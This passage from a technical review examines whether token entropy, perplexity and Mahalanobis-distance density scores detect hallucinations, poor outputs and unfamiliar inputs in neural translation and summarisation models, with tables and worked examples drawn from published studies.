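The columns differ in more than domain. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used log-probability to help choose their translations, whereas Xu and colleagues mostly chose ones with low BLEU, so hallucinations had to be distinguished from other poor translations. Still, the two German-English models had the same architecture and roughly similar amounts of training data, and detection with COMET-QE improved while detection with the model's own probability got much worse. Choosing harder examples would not obviously produce that pattern.

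Xu and colleagues got the best overall results from a tiny classifier with nine inputs based on the pattern of source contribution. It had an AUROC of 0.914 on the legislation and 0.965 on the talks. A much larger classifier, trained on synthetic hallucinations, reached 0.933 on the talks but 0.456 on the legislation, so domain shift can degrade a detector as well as a translation model.

### Language models and low-resource languages

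The models in these hallucination studies were small, specialised translators. Large language models, which are trained on far more text, now do much of the same work. Dinh and Niehues tested one, Tower, a 7-billion-parameter model adapted for translation. Its raw probability correlated with translation quality at 0.158 for English-German and 0.005 for Chinese-English. Token entropy did much better, at 0.399 and 0.232, and BoostedProb was only slightly ahead of that, at 0.414 and 0.240. So in 2025 the probability of the chosen tokens was still a poor guide to quality, even for two of the best-resourced languages, though the full distribution contained some useful information. The test measured overall quality and did not separate hallucinations from lesser errors, or familiar text from unfamiliar text.

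Languages with little training data pose a related problem, because almost any sentence may be unlike what the model has seen. When Cheng and Vlachos compared scores with human ratings, mean token surprisal had a correlation of 0.574 for Estonian-English but only 0.325 for Nepali-English. A version of their similarity measure that scores a single translation reached 0.648 for Nepali-English. It benefited from a strong English similarity model, since English was the target language. A comparable model might not exist for translation into Nepali, and Cheng and Vlachos acknowledge this limitation.

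Flores and colleagues tested confidence signals on Filipino-English translation. With BART, tail thinness correlated better with BLEU than average token probability did (0.649 versus 0.473). With Flan-T5 it correlated worse (0.380 versus 0.468), and comparing several outputs with one another gave the highest correlation, 0.508. They also found that Flan-T5 sometimes confidently mistranslated a few key terms, changing the meaning of the sentence. Methods that allow for several good wordings don't catch this kind of error, because the model assigns high probability to a wrong one.

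## Summarisation: token entropy as a sign of unsupported content

Unlike a translator, a summariser chooses what to leave out, so two good summaries of one article can share very few words. Token entropy is therefore high at many points in a sound summary, and a system that treats it as a warning has to distinguish uncertainty about what to include or how to word it from uncertainty about the facts.

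### Where a summariser has choices

Suppose an article reports that a council has voted to close Elm Road library. A summary could open with the council, the library, the protesters or the cost, so the model spreads its probability widely. Once it has written "Elm Road", the next word is almost certain to be "library". After that, entropy rises again, because the sentence could end there or continue with a date or a reason.

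Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured token entropy in versions of two pre-trained models, PEGASUS and BART, trained on two English news datasets. Summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset mostly reuse the article's wording, while XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reword heavily. The researchers counted a pair of consecutive words as copied if it appeared in the article and as novel otherwise. They computed entropy over only the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, because the two models have vocabularies of different sizes.

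| Median entropy, in nats | Copied pairs | Novel pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.95 | 2.27 | 1.32 |
| XSum | 1.20 | 1.75 | 0.55 |

Exponentiating an entropy in nats gives the number of equally likely options that would produce it. On CNN/Daily Mail, this is about 2.6 options for a copied pair and 9.7 for a novel pair. On XSum, where the models reword most, the figures are 3.3 and 5.8, so entropy separates copying from rewording much less clearly.

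Entropy was highest at the start of a sentence in both datasets. On CNN/Daily Mail it fell below 2 nats after the first fifth of the sentence, while on XSum it began to fall considerably only after four fifths. Xu, Desai and Durrett read the summaries and found that the CNN/Daily Mail models typically made a few uncertain choices to settle on a source sentence and then copied it. The models' attention fits this account, because at low-entropy steps it concentrated on the places in the article where the last word written and the next word occur. Some of the lowest values were for short facts such as "16 felony counts", whose three words had entropies of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.01.

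Copied text can still be unsupported. A summary can copy "16 felony counts" and attach it to the wrong defendant, while a word pair that does not appear in the source may be an accurate paraphrase. Xu, Desai and Durrett did not check the summaries' facts, so their results explain what raises or lowers entropy but do not show whether it can detect errors.

### Does hallucination rise with entropy?

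Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, divide the vocabulary at each position into tokens that suit the input and tokens that would make the output false. Entropy is then the sum of two parts:

H = −Σ_suitable p log p − Σ_unsuitable p log p

The second part is close to zero when the model gives almost no probability to unsuitable tokens, but also when a single unsuitable token has nearly all the probability. Total entropy can be high because of the first part alone. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether entropy predicts hallucination in practice.

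Xiao and Wang tested image captioning and the description of Wikipedia tables, where the output has to match an input, as in summarisation. They labelled the verbs in about 400 captions from each of four models. In the best model, a transformer, 3% of the verbs with an entropy of 0.8 or less were wrong for the image, compared with 44% of those above 4.0. In the three older models, the error rate rose from 0% to between 22% and 31%. For the tables, they judged 99% of the sentences in the lowest 5% by average entropy to be faithful, compared with 79% in the middle 5% and 41% in the highest 5%.

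Hallucination became more common as entropy rose, but most verbs in the highest band were still correct. Only 46% of the table sentences with the highest entropy were fluent, so a user could probably distrust them without an entropy score.

Xiao and Wang also separated data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty by training five copies of each captioning model. Data uncertainty is the average of the copies' entropies. Knowledge uncertainty is what remains when that average is subtracted from the entropy of their pooled prediction:

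knowledge uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If three copies of a model each give three possible tokens a probability of one third, the pooled entropy and the average entropy are both 1.10 nats, so knowledge uncertainty is zero. If each copy instead gives 0.98 to a different token, the pooled entropy is still 1.10 nats, but the average is only 0.11, so knowledge uncertainty is 0.99. Token entropy from the pooled prediction cannot distinguish the two cases. Knowledge uncertainty correlated better with hallucination than data uncertainty did in all four models (0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30), though neither correlation is strong.

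Penalising uncertainty had drawbacks. With a heavy penalty on knowledge uncertainty during beam search, one captioning model's rate of hallucinated objects fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but it also mentioned 11% fewer objects. With a heavy penalty on data uncertainty, 28% of its captions became generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". On the tables, a moderate penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but a stronger one lowered it to 80%, while fluency fell from 92% to 73%. With 100 sentences per setting, a five-point change in faithfulness could easily be chance.

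### A decoder that changes its objective

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, brought the idea to summarisation. They suspected that an uncertain summariser falls back on words that were frequent in training, whatever the article contains. Their decoder therefore penalises such words, but only when entropy reaches a threshold τ:

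score(yₜ) = log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) − λ × [Hₜ ≥ τ] × log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The first term is the token's log-probability given the article x. The bracket is 1 if the summariser's entropy is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The last probability comes from a separate language model that does not see the article, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ = 1 and the bracket is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the article and the token, which measures how much more likely the article makes the token.

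Suppose the summariser has to name a witness and gives "Smith" a probability of 0.20 and "Okafor" 0.15, while the language model gives them 0.10 and 0.001. Ordinary decoding would choose "Smith". With λ = 0.656, the value chosen for BART, "Smith" scores −0.10 and "Okafor" 2.63, so "Okafor" is chosen instead. But a third name, with a probability of 0.001 from the summariser and one in a million from the language model, would score 2.16 and also beat "Smith". Because the rule favours words with a low probability under the language model, it can promote a word that also has a very low probability under the summariser, which is a good reason to apply it sparingly.

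To check that entropy marks the right moments, van der Poel and colleagues used 500 human-written XSum summaries in which annotators had marked the words that the article did not support. In one model, average entropy was 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported span, 2.45 at later tokens of the span and 2.39 at supported tokens. In the other model, the figures were 4.20, 3.74 and 3.81. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which model is which, and the main text gives 3.69 for the last figure.)

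Entropy rose where an unsupported span began, then returned to about its normal level. This resembles the drift proposed for translation, in which a weak opening leads to a confident continuation. Averaging entropy over the whole summary would largely hide the rise. However, people wrote these unsupported words, and the models only assigned probabilities to them. Entropy may well be different for unsupported words that a model generates itself, because the model gave those words enough probability to generate them.

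The table shows how the new rule affected the summaries. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares with the reference in the same order. FACTScore and FactCC are automatic checks of factuality. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Model and decoding | ROUGE-L | FACTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained only on XSum, beam search | 0.252 | 0.155 | 0.221 |
| The same, entropy-gated | 0.249 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
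| BART, beam search | 0.372 | 0.126 | 0.232 |
| BART, entropy-gated | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.227 |

Overlap with the references hardly changed. Applying the penalty at every token would have lowered ROUGE-L by about 3%, compared with 1% for the gated version, so the threshold limits the loss. The effect on factuality is unclear, because one check improved and the other got worse. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its detector was trained on XSum, which is reasonable, but BART's gain of 0.002 is too small to matter. They also chose λ and τ using the 500 annotated summaries, and did no human evaluation of the output. In their example, about a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist, the gated rule led the weaker model to write that a crash had "killed a couple".

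In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) refine the comparison by measuring each token's probability against its probability given the article's domain or topic. They theorise that the topic itself prompts the model to write what is typical of that topic. They report more faithful summaries on XSum.

### A faithful paraphrase and an invented name

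Two hypothetical cases show how a system can go wrong by treating high entropy as a sign of unsupported content. In the first, the article reports that the council voted to close the library, and the summary begins "Councillors have". The model assigns a probability of 0.25 each to "agreed" and "voted", 0.20 to "decided", and 0.15 each to "chosen" and "opted". The entropy is 1.58 nats, well above the median for copied text on XSum, yet every option is faithful to the article.

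In the second example, an article about a bakery refers to its owner only as Mr Einstein. News summaries usually give full names, so the model adds a first name, assigning a probability of 0.97 to "Albert" and 0.01 to each of three others. The entropy is 0.17 nats. A threshold of 1 nat would flag the harmless verb in the first example but miss the invented name. Entropy-gated decoding would not help either, because the entropy is too low to trigger its penalty.

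Training encourages the second kind of error. Van der Poel and colleagues acknowledge that XSum's reference summaries often contain details missing from the article. A model trained on these summaries learns to add such details, and it can do so with low entropy when they are easy to predict.

### Calibrating a summariser

*On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether uncertainty methods make a summariser's probabilities more trustworthy. The researchers trained T5, a text-generation model from Google, on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and Reddit posts, and compared the ordinary model with six alternatives. These included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten models, and a final layer (SNGP) that accounts for how far an input lies from the training data.

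Their calibration figures for whole summaries are easy to misread. The ordinary model's ECE was only 0.0003 to 0.0027 because its confidence and accuracy were both near zero. A summary counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, which almost never happens, and the model's confidence in it, the product of its token probabilities, is also tiny.

The ordinary model's token-level ECE looks very poor, at between 0.46 and 0.77, but this measure counts a token as right only if the reference has the same token at the same position. If the reference is "Police have arrested a man" and the summary is "Police say they have arrested a man", every word after the first counts as wrong. Neither figure measures how often a confident summary is accurate.

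Comparisons between methods are more informative, and they show that calibration and quality do not always improve together. Monte Carlo dropout cut average token-level ECE from 0.61 to 0.48, but ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, fell from 36.1 to 35.1. The ensemble with SNGP had the best average ROUGE-1, 36.9, but did not change token-level ECE.

Zablotskaia and colleagues also tested selective generation by removing the summaries with the lowest length-normalised log-probability and averaging ROUGE over the rest. Among the single-model methods, dropout with SNGP generally did best on CNN/Daily Mail. On XSum and Reddit, it did best only after the system withheld more than 60% of the summaries, a rate few users would accept.

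### Summaries compared with translations and answers

The broadest comparison comes from Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They ran the same uncertainty scores on several tasks with two language models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B, neither of them tuned to follow instructions. Their measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). As a system withholds more and more of its least confident outputs, the average quality of the rest traces a curve, and PRR compares the area A under that curve with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

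PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A perfect score has a PRR of 1, one no better than random ordering has a PRR of 0, and one that tends to rank worse outputs above better ones has a negative PRR. If random ordering gives an area of 0.60, perfect ordering gives 0.80 and the score gives 0.65, the PRR is 0.25.

In the table, the first number in each cell is for Stable LM and the second is for Mistral. AlignScore uses a language model to compare the output with the reference. Semantic entropy samples several outputs, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Conditional PMI is van der Poel and colleagues' decoding score, used here to rank finished outputs.

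| Score | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, AlignScore | German-English, COMET | German-English, AlignScore | TriviaQA, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.24 / 0.06 | −0.09 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.56 / 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.20 / −0.19 | 0.02 / −0.15 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.64 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.00 / 0.07 | −0.41 / −0.33 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
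| Semantic entropy | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Conditional PMI | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.28 | −0.20 / −0.11 | −0.05 / −0.03 | −0.20 / −0.15 |

Token scores were clearly useful for short trivia answers and for translations scored with COMET. They were erratic on summaries, and mean token entropy did much worse than random when the summaries were scored with AlignScore. Output length cannot explain the difference between summarisation and translation, because the reference summaries average 30 tokens and the German-English reference translations average 34. The input lengths differ far more. Articles average 544 tokens and passages to translate average 53, so a summariser has much more content to choose from.

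Vashurin and colleagues also tested claim-conditioned probability, a score that ignores harmless rewording. A second model classifies whether each likely alternative to a token preserves or contradicts the meaning. The token's score is the probability of the alternatives that preserve the meaning, divided by the total probability of those that preserve or contradict it. In the library example, all five verbs preserve the meaning, so "agreed" scores 1. But "Albert" still scores 0.97, because the method doesn't check the summary against the article.

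On biographies written by Mistral, this score separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for maximum token entropy. The claims were labelled by GPT-4, whose labels matched human annotations on 98% of a sample of 97 claims. On XSum, the score's PRR was between −0.09 and 0.06, no better than random, so harmless rewording cannot be the only problem there.

### Poor metrics or a poor signal?

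Some of the weakness comes from how researchers measure quality. On the German-English translations, Stable LM's sequence probability had a PRR of 0.50 by COMET and 0.11 by AlignScore, for the same translations and probabilities. For Stable LM on XSum, conditional PMI looked excellent by ROUGE-L but nearly useless by AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues think this difference may reflect the limits of ROUGE-L.

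The XSum summaries were a poor test because there were few good ones to rank above the bad ones. Their average AlignScore was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, compared with more than 0.8 for the translations. The comparison with a reference also penalises summaries for reporting true facts from the article that the reference leaves out, so a low score is not evidence of hallucination.

*Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 uncertainty methods using 31 quality metrics and found that the ranking of methods depended on the metric. Even metrics meant to measure the same property gave different rankings. The table shows PRR for Llama 2's summaries of emails, judged on factual consistency.

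| Consistency metric | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, given the source | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| SummaC | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, given the reference | −0.25 | −0.01 |

Over all 31 metrics, the average was −0.05 for sequence probability and 0.06 for mean token entropy. He and colleagues found that the uncertainty methods also struggled to achieve a positive PRR against human ratings on a set of 100 dialogues. That result may be weak evidence about token entropy, because GPT-3.5 wrote summaries for this test and He and colleagues treat it as a model that returns only text.

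On XSum, mean token entropy had a PRR of −0.41 and −0.33 for the two models, while semantic entropy reached 0.30 and 0.28 on the same summaries, with AlignScore as the quality metric in both cases. Poor metrics can explain values that are near zero or change sign between metrics, but they do not easily explain this gap. AlignScore evidently captured some difference in quality, and mean token entropy tended to rank the better summaries as less reliable in both models. Part of the reason may be that a model without instruction tuning can repeat itself or copy a stretch of the article instead of summarising it, and such text has low entropy at almost every token. Vashurin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a threshold on mean token entropy would accept the copied text and withhold genuine attempts at a summary.

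## A news summariser and a news translator tested on other kinds of text

The owner of a summariser trained on BBC articles may want to know whether a new text is unlike the training articles and whether its summary will be any good. A score can predict one well and the other badly. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity on both in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. It was unreliable at detecting unfamiliar text, and it predicted the quality of summaries less well the further the text was from the training data. They also proposed density scores, which measure how far the model's internal representation of an input or output is from those of the training data. These detected unfamiliar text far better, but they were often poor at ranking outputs by quality within a single kind of text.

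### The two models and their test texts

The summariser was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum's BBC articles. Ren and colleagues tested it on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, news from 38 other publications (Newsroom), personal stories from Reddit, forum threads, and chat dialogues (SAMSum). They class the CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom articles as near-OOD and the rest as far-OOD. Counts of word sequences shared with the training articles support this division. The overlap score is 7.3 for unseen BBC articles, 6.2 for CNN/Daily Mail articles and 1.2 for the dialogues.

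The translator was a small English-French model trained on WMT data. The tests used news and news discussions from other WMT test sets, legal and medical documents, IT manuals, the Koran, film subtitles and noisy comments from Reddit.

Ren and colleagues describe a common failure on CNN articles, in which the summariser outputs only "All images are copyrighted". It did this for a CNN/Daily Mail article about a man who fled from the police into a creek in his underwear, and for another about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible score. The sentence is fluent and looks like web page boilerplate, which a model could easily learn to generate with high probability.

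### Perplexity and unfamiliar text

To flag unfamiliar text, perplexity should be higher for outputs on that text than for outputs on familiar text. For CNN/Daily Mail articles, its AUROC was 0.424, meaning that in a random pair of one CNN/Daily Mail summary and one BBC summary, the CNN/Daily Mail summary has higher perplexity only 42.4% of the time. The summariser therefore tended to be slightly more confident on the unfamiliar article. The translator's AUROCs were even lower, at 0.343 for IT text, 0.359 for subtitles and 0.363 for medical text.

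Treating low perplexity as the warning sign, instead of high perplexity, would improve detection on some kinds of text and worsen it on others. It would raise AUROCs of 0.424 and 0.343 to 0.576 and 0.657, because both are below 0.5, but it would lower the AUROC on Reddit stories from 0.909 to 0.091. To choose the right direction, an operator would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar text was coming, and would then not need a detector.

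Copying may partly explain the low perplexity on CNN/Daily Mail. Xu, Desai and Durrett found that copied text tends to have low entropy, and the CNN/Daily Mail articles are full of captions that already read like summaries. One summary that Ren and colleagues print, about a football manager's transfer plans, repeats a photo caption from the article word for word. They did not test this explanation.

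Using more compute helped only with the easier cases. Averaging perplexity over ten outputs made with Monte Carlo dropout took roughly ten times the compute of a single output. It raised the AUROC on Reddit stories to 0.976 but reached only 0.497 on CNN/Daily Mail.

### The Mahalanobis distance

A density score ignores the probabilities and uses the vectors that the model computes on the way to them. For an input, the calculation runs as follows:

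1. Take the vector that the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, computes for each token. Average these vectors to get a single vector z, which has 512 numbers in the translator.
2. Do the same for a sample of training inputs. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 for the summariser and 100,000 for the translator.
3. Compute the mean μ of the sample vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
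4. For a new input, compute its squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD). If each input were represented by one number, it would be (z − μ)² / σ², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With many numbers, Σ⁻¹ also accounts for the correlations between them.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers, a and b, with a mean of (0, 0). Each has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together:

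Σ = [2 1; 1 2], Σ⁻¹ = ⅓ [2 −1; −1 2]

MD(a, b) = (2a² − 2ab + 2b²) / 3

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 units from the mean in a straight line. But MD is (8 − 8 + 8) / 3 = 2.67 for (2, 2) and (8 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 8 for (2, −2), where one coordinate is high and the other is low.

### The relative distance

A text can be far from the training mean for reasons that have little to do with its domain. Ren and colleagues therefore fit a second mean and covariance to a broad background collection, which was general web pages for the summariser and web sentences for the translator. The relative Mahalanobis distance, or RMD, subtracts the distance from the background, MD₀:

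RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

To continue the example, suppose the background has a mean of (2, −2), a variance of 4 for each number and no covariance. Then MD₀(a, b) = ((a − 2)² + (b + 2)²) / 4.

| Point | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.67 | 4 | −1.33 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 0 |

MD places the last two points equally far from the in-domain data. RMD separates them because (2, −2) is typical of the background data, while (−2, 2) is unusual for both the in-domain and background data.

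The subtraction has a probabilistic meaning. If the vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the negative logarithm of their density is half of MD plus a constant:

−log p(z) = ½ MD(z) + constant

Half of RMD is therefore the log of the ratio of the background density to the training density, apart from a constant. A negative RMD suggests familiar text and a positive one unfamiliar text, but zero is only a rough boundary because RMD leaves out the constant. At (−2, 2), for example, the training density is still 2.3 times the background density. The constant is the same for every input, so leaving it out doesn't affect rankings or AUROC.

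The output versions of MD and RMD use vectors from the decoder, which generates the text. The training distribution comes from human-written references, and the background distribution from the model's own outputs on web text. Ren and colleagues chose the model's outputs partly because they may contain the defects that appear on unfamiliar inputs, which sharpens the contrast between the two distributions. They also trained a simple classifier to separate training vectors from background vectors, as an alternative to RMD.

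All of this adds very little computation, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors and a sample of its training data. Someone whose interface returns only text therefore cannot do it.

### What the distances detect

The table gives the AUROC for detecting each kind of unfamiliar text.

| Text | Perplexity | Input MD | Input RMD | Output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summariser* | | | | |
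| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| *Translator* | | | | |
| IT | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.922 |
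| Law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.355 |

RMD beat perplexity by a clear margin on everything except legal text. For summaries of other news, the output was more informative than the input. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the references.

No method detected the legal text. The best AUROC was 0.511, and changing the background collection to sentences from general web pages lowered input RMD's AUROC to 0.269. Ren and colleagues point to vocabulary. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8% occur in the training data, the highest share of any test set, compared with 45.4% for unseen WMT text. But for sequences of two to four words, the overlap was slightly lower than for the unseen WMT text. Overlap can explain why legal text is hard to distinguish from the training data, but it does not really explain why the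 score so often ranked legal text as the more familiar of the two.

The failure would have done users little harm, because a system that refused legal documents as out-of-distribution would have withheld its best translations. On BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference on a scale from 0 to 1, the translator averaged 0.781 on legal text and 0.674 on unseen WMT text.

### Perplexity and the quality of summaries

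To find out whether the scores predict quality, Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets, on a scale of 1 to 5. Three workers rated each summary, and the study used their median rating. The table gives the average rating, divided by 5, and Kendall's rank correlation τ between each score and the ratings. τ is the share of summary pairs that the score ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks in the wrong order. The combined score adds perplexity and output RMD, as explained below.

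| Dataset | Average rating | Perplexity | Input RMD | Output RMD | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (XSum) | 0.698 | 0.256 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.624 | 0.186 | −0.033 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit stories | 0.450 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Dialogues | 0.376 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All four pooled | | 0.300 | 0.336 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

Perplexity's correlation falls from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on dialogues. Ignoring ties, it puts about 63% of pairs in the right order on BBC articles and about 53% on dialogues. Output RMD reached 0.314 on the same dialogue summaries, so their ratings varied in a way that a score could pick up, and uniformly bad summaries don't explain perplexity's drop.

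Yet perplexity's correlation on the pooled data, 0.300, is higher than on any single dataset, because most of the pairs in the pool combine summaries from different datasets. Four hundred summaries form 79,800 pairs, and 60,000 of them are of this kind. A dialogue summary usually has higher perplexity than a BBC summary (the AUROC was 0.851) and usually has a lower rating, so these pairs tend to raise the correlation. The increase comes from distinguishing dialogues from news articles, which does not help someone who has a hundred dialogue summaries and wants to find the bad ones.

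Input RMD shows the same effect more clearly. Its correlation was close to zero on three of the four datasets but 0.336 on the pool. A pooled correlation therefore depends heavily on which datasets the pool contains and in what proportions.

With only 100 human-rated summaries, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.13 in either direction even if there were no real relationship, so perplexity's correlations for Reddit stories and dialogues are indistinguishable from zero. Even the drop from 0.256 to 0.068 is at the edge of what chance could produce. But Ren and colleagues also measured quality with ROUGE-1, which they could compute for many more summaries, and again found that perplexity's correlation with quality fell as RMD rose.

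Detecting unfamiliar text well can make a score worse at predicting quality. The classifier trained on output vectors separated CNN/Daily Mail from BBC articles almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.958 for output RMD. But the summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles were nearly as good as those of BBC articles, so this separation was the wrong reason to withhold them. Across the four datasets, the classifier's correlation with the ratings was 0.213, lower than perplexity's. RMD scores for other news fall between those for BBC news and dialogues, as does the quality of the summaries.

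### Perplexity and the quality of translations

Perplexity held up better on translations. Its correlation with BLEURT was 0.309 on unseen WMT text, between 0.22 and 0.23 on the medical, IT, subtitle and Koran texts, and 0.341 on Reddit comments. The IT results show that a score's ability to detect unfamiliar text can differ greatly from its ability to predict translation quality. Perplexity was the worst detector of unfamiliar text in the comparison, at 0.343, but still ranked the translations moderately well (τ = 0.225). Input RMD detected IT text almost perfectly, at 0.959, but had no useful relation to translation quality (τ = −0.060).

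Pooling did not help perplexity here. Its correlation over all ten test sets was 0.286, a little below the figure for WMT text alone. The translator's perplexity hardly separated good domains from bad ones, so comparisons between domains added little, which fits the explanation for summaries.

In Ren and colleagues' tests, perplexity correlated best with translation quality on legal text, at 0.389. But when Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tested a German-English translator, probability was worse than guessing at detecting hallucinations in translations of European legislation. Most of the translations in Xu and colleagues' sample had low BLEU scores, while Ren and colleagues' translator handled legal text very well. Perplexity may be able to rank ordinary translations of legal text and still fail to detect the confident hallucinations that matter most.

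### Withholding the worst outputs

Because perplexity and RMD fail in different places, Ren and colleagues combined them. They rank all the outputs by each score, convert the ranks to percentiles and add the two:

combined = percentile(perplexity) + percentile(RMD)

A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for RMD gets a combined score of 115, and one at the 60th and 30th gets 90. The combined score would therefore withhold the 115 summary before the other, while perplexity alone would reverse that order. The two "All images are copyrighted" summaries had the worst combined scores of all the CNN/Daily Mail examples, although the figures printed for them don't show how much perplexity contributed.

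A quality-abstention curve shows how such a score would work in use. It plots the average quality of the remaining outputs against the abstention rate, which is the share of outputs withheld. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is based on the same kind of curve. The table gives the area under the curve, where higher is better.

| Score | Summaries, human rating | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
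| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.627 |
| RMD | 0.474 | 0.623 |
| Separate quality model | 0.469 | 0.644 |
| Combined | 0.478 | 0.647 |

RMD is the output version for summaries and the input version for translations. The separate quality model for summaries checks whether the article supports the summary, and the one for translations is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The average rating of all the summaries was 0.54, which is higher than every area in the summary column, so the curves evidently don't cover the full range of abstention rates. The areas are useful only for comparing scores with one another, and the differences are small.

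For summaries, RMD was better than perplexity at almost every abstention rate. The combined score removed Reddit stories and dialogues first, and it kept nearly all the BBC and CNN/Daily Mail summaries until the system had withheld 30% of the total. For translations, perplexity was the better single score until the system had withheld 65% of them, after which RMD was better. Few translation services could withhold that much of their output, so perplexity was the better choice of the two for practical use.

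The benefit of combining perplexity with output RMD also depends on the mix of inputs. Three quarters of the rated summaries came from unfamiliar sources. On the BBC articles alone, adding output RMD barely changed perplexity's correlation, from 0.256 to 0.250. A service that receives mostly BBC articles and a few dialogues would gain mainly on the dialogues.

### A second translator, with different results

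Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this experiment in *AP-OOD*, using a summariser of the same type and a newly trained translator. Their perplexity results were similar to the earlier ones for summaries but not for translation.

| Text | Perplexity AUROC, 2022 | Perplexity AUROC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Reddit stories (summaries) | 0.909 | 0.826 |
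| IT (translation) | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Subtitles (translation) | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Medical (translation) | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Law (translation) | 0.392 | 0.451 |

The 0.343 for IT text therefore describes one translator, not translation in general. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity works better for translation than for summarisation because a source sentence allows fewer valid outputs. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why two translators trained on the same English-French data gave such different results. One difference is that Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000. Longer training could make a model confident on a wider range of text, though neither team tested this.

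With the new translator, perplexity also had a slightly higher average AUROC than the plain Mahalanobis distance of the output (0.723 versus 0.715). The main comparison did not include RMD, which had been the stronger density score in 2022.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute part of the plain distance's weakness to its first step, which averages the token vectors. Suppose a familiar text has two tokens with vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to about (0, 0), so any distance computed from the average is nearly the same for both. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to give more weight and measures distances along several learned directions. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, it raised the AUROC for inputs from 0.690 to 0.975. Legal text remained difficult, with an AUROC of 0.632.

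### Distances inside large language models

All these models have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. Most large language models have only a decoder, which processes the prompt and the answer with the same layers. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on decoder-only models too. The evidence so far is mixed, though Hofmann and colleagues report that AP-OOD is also effective on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model.

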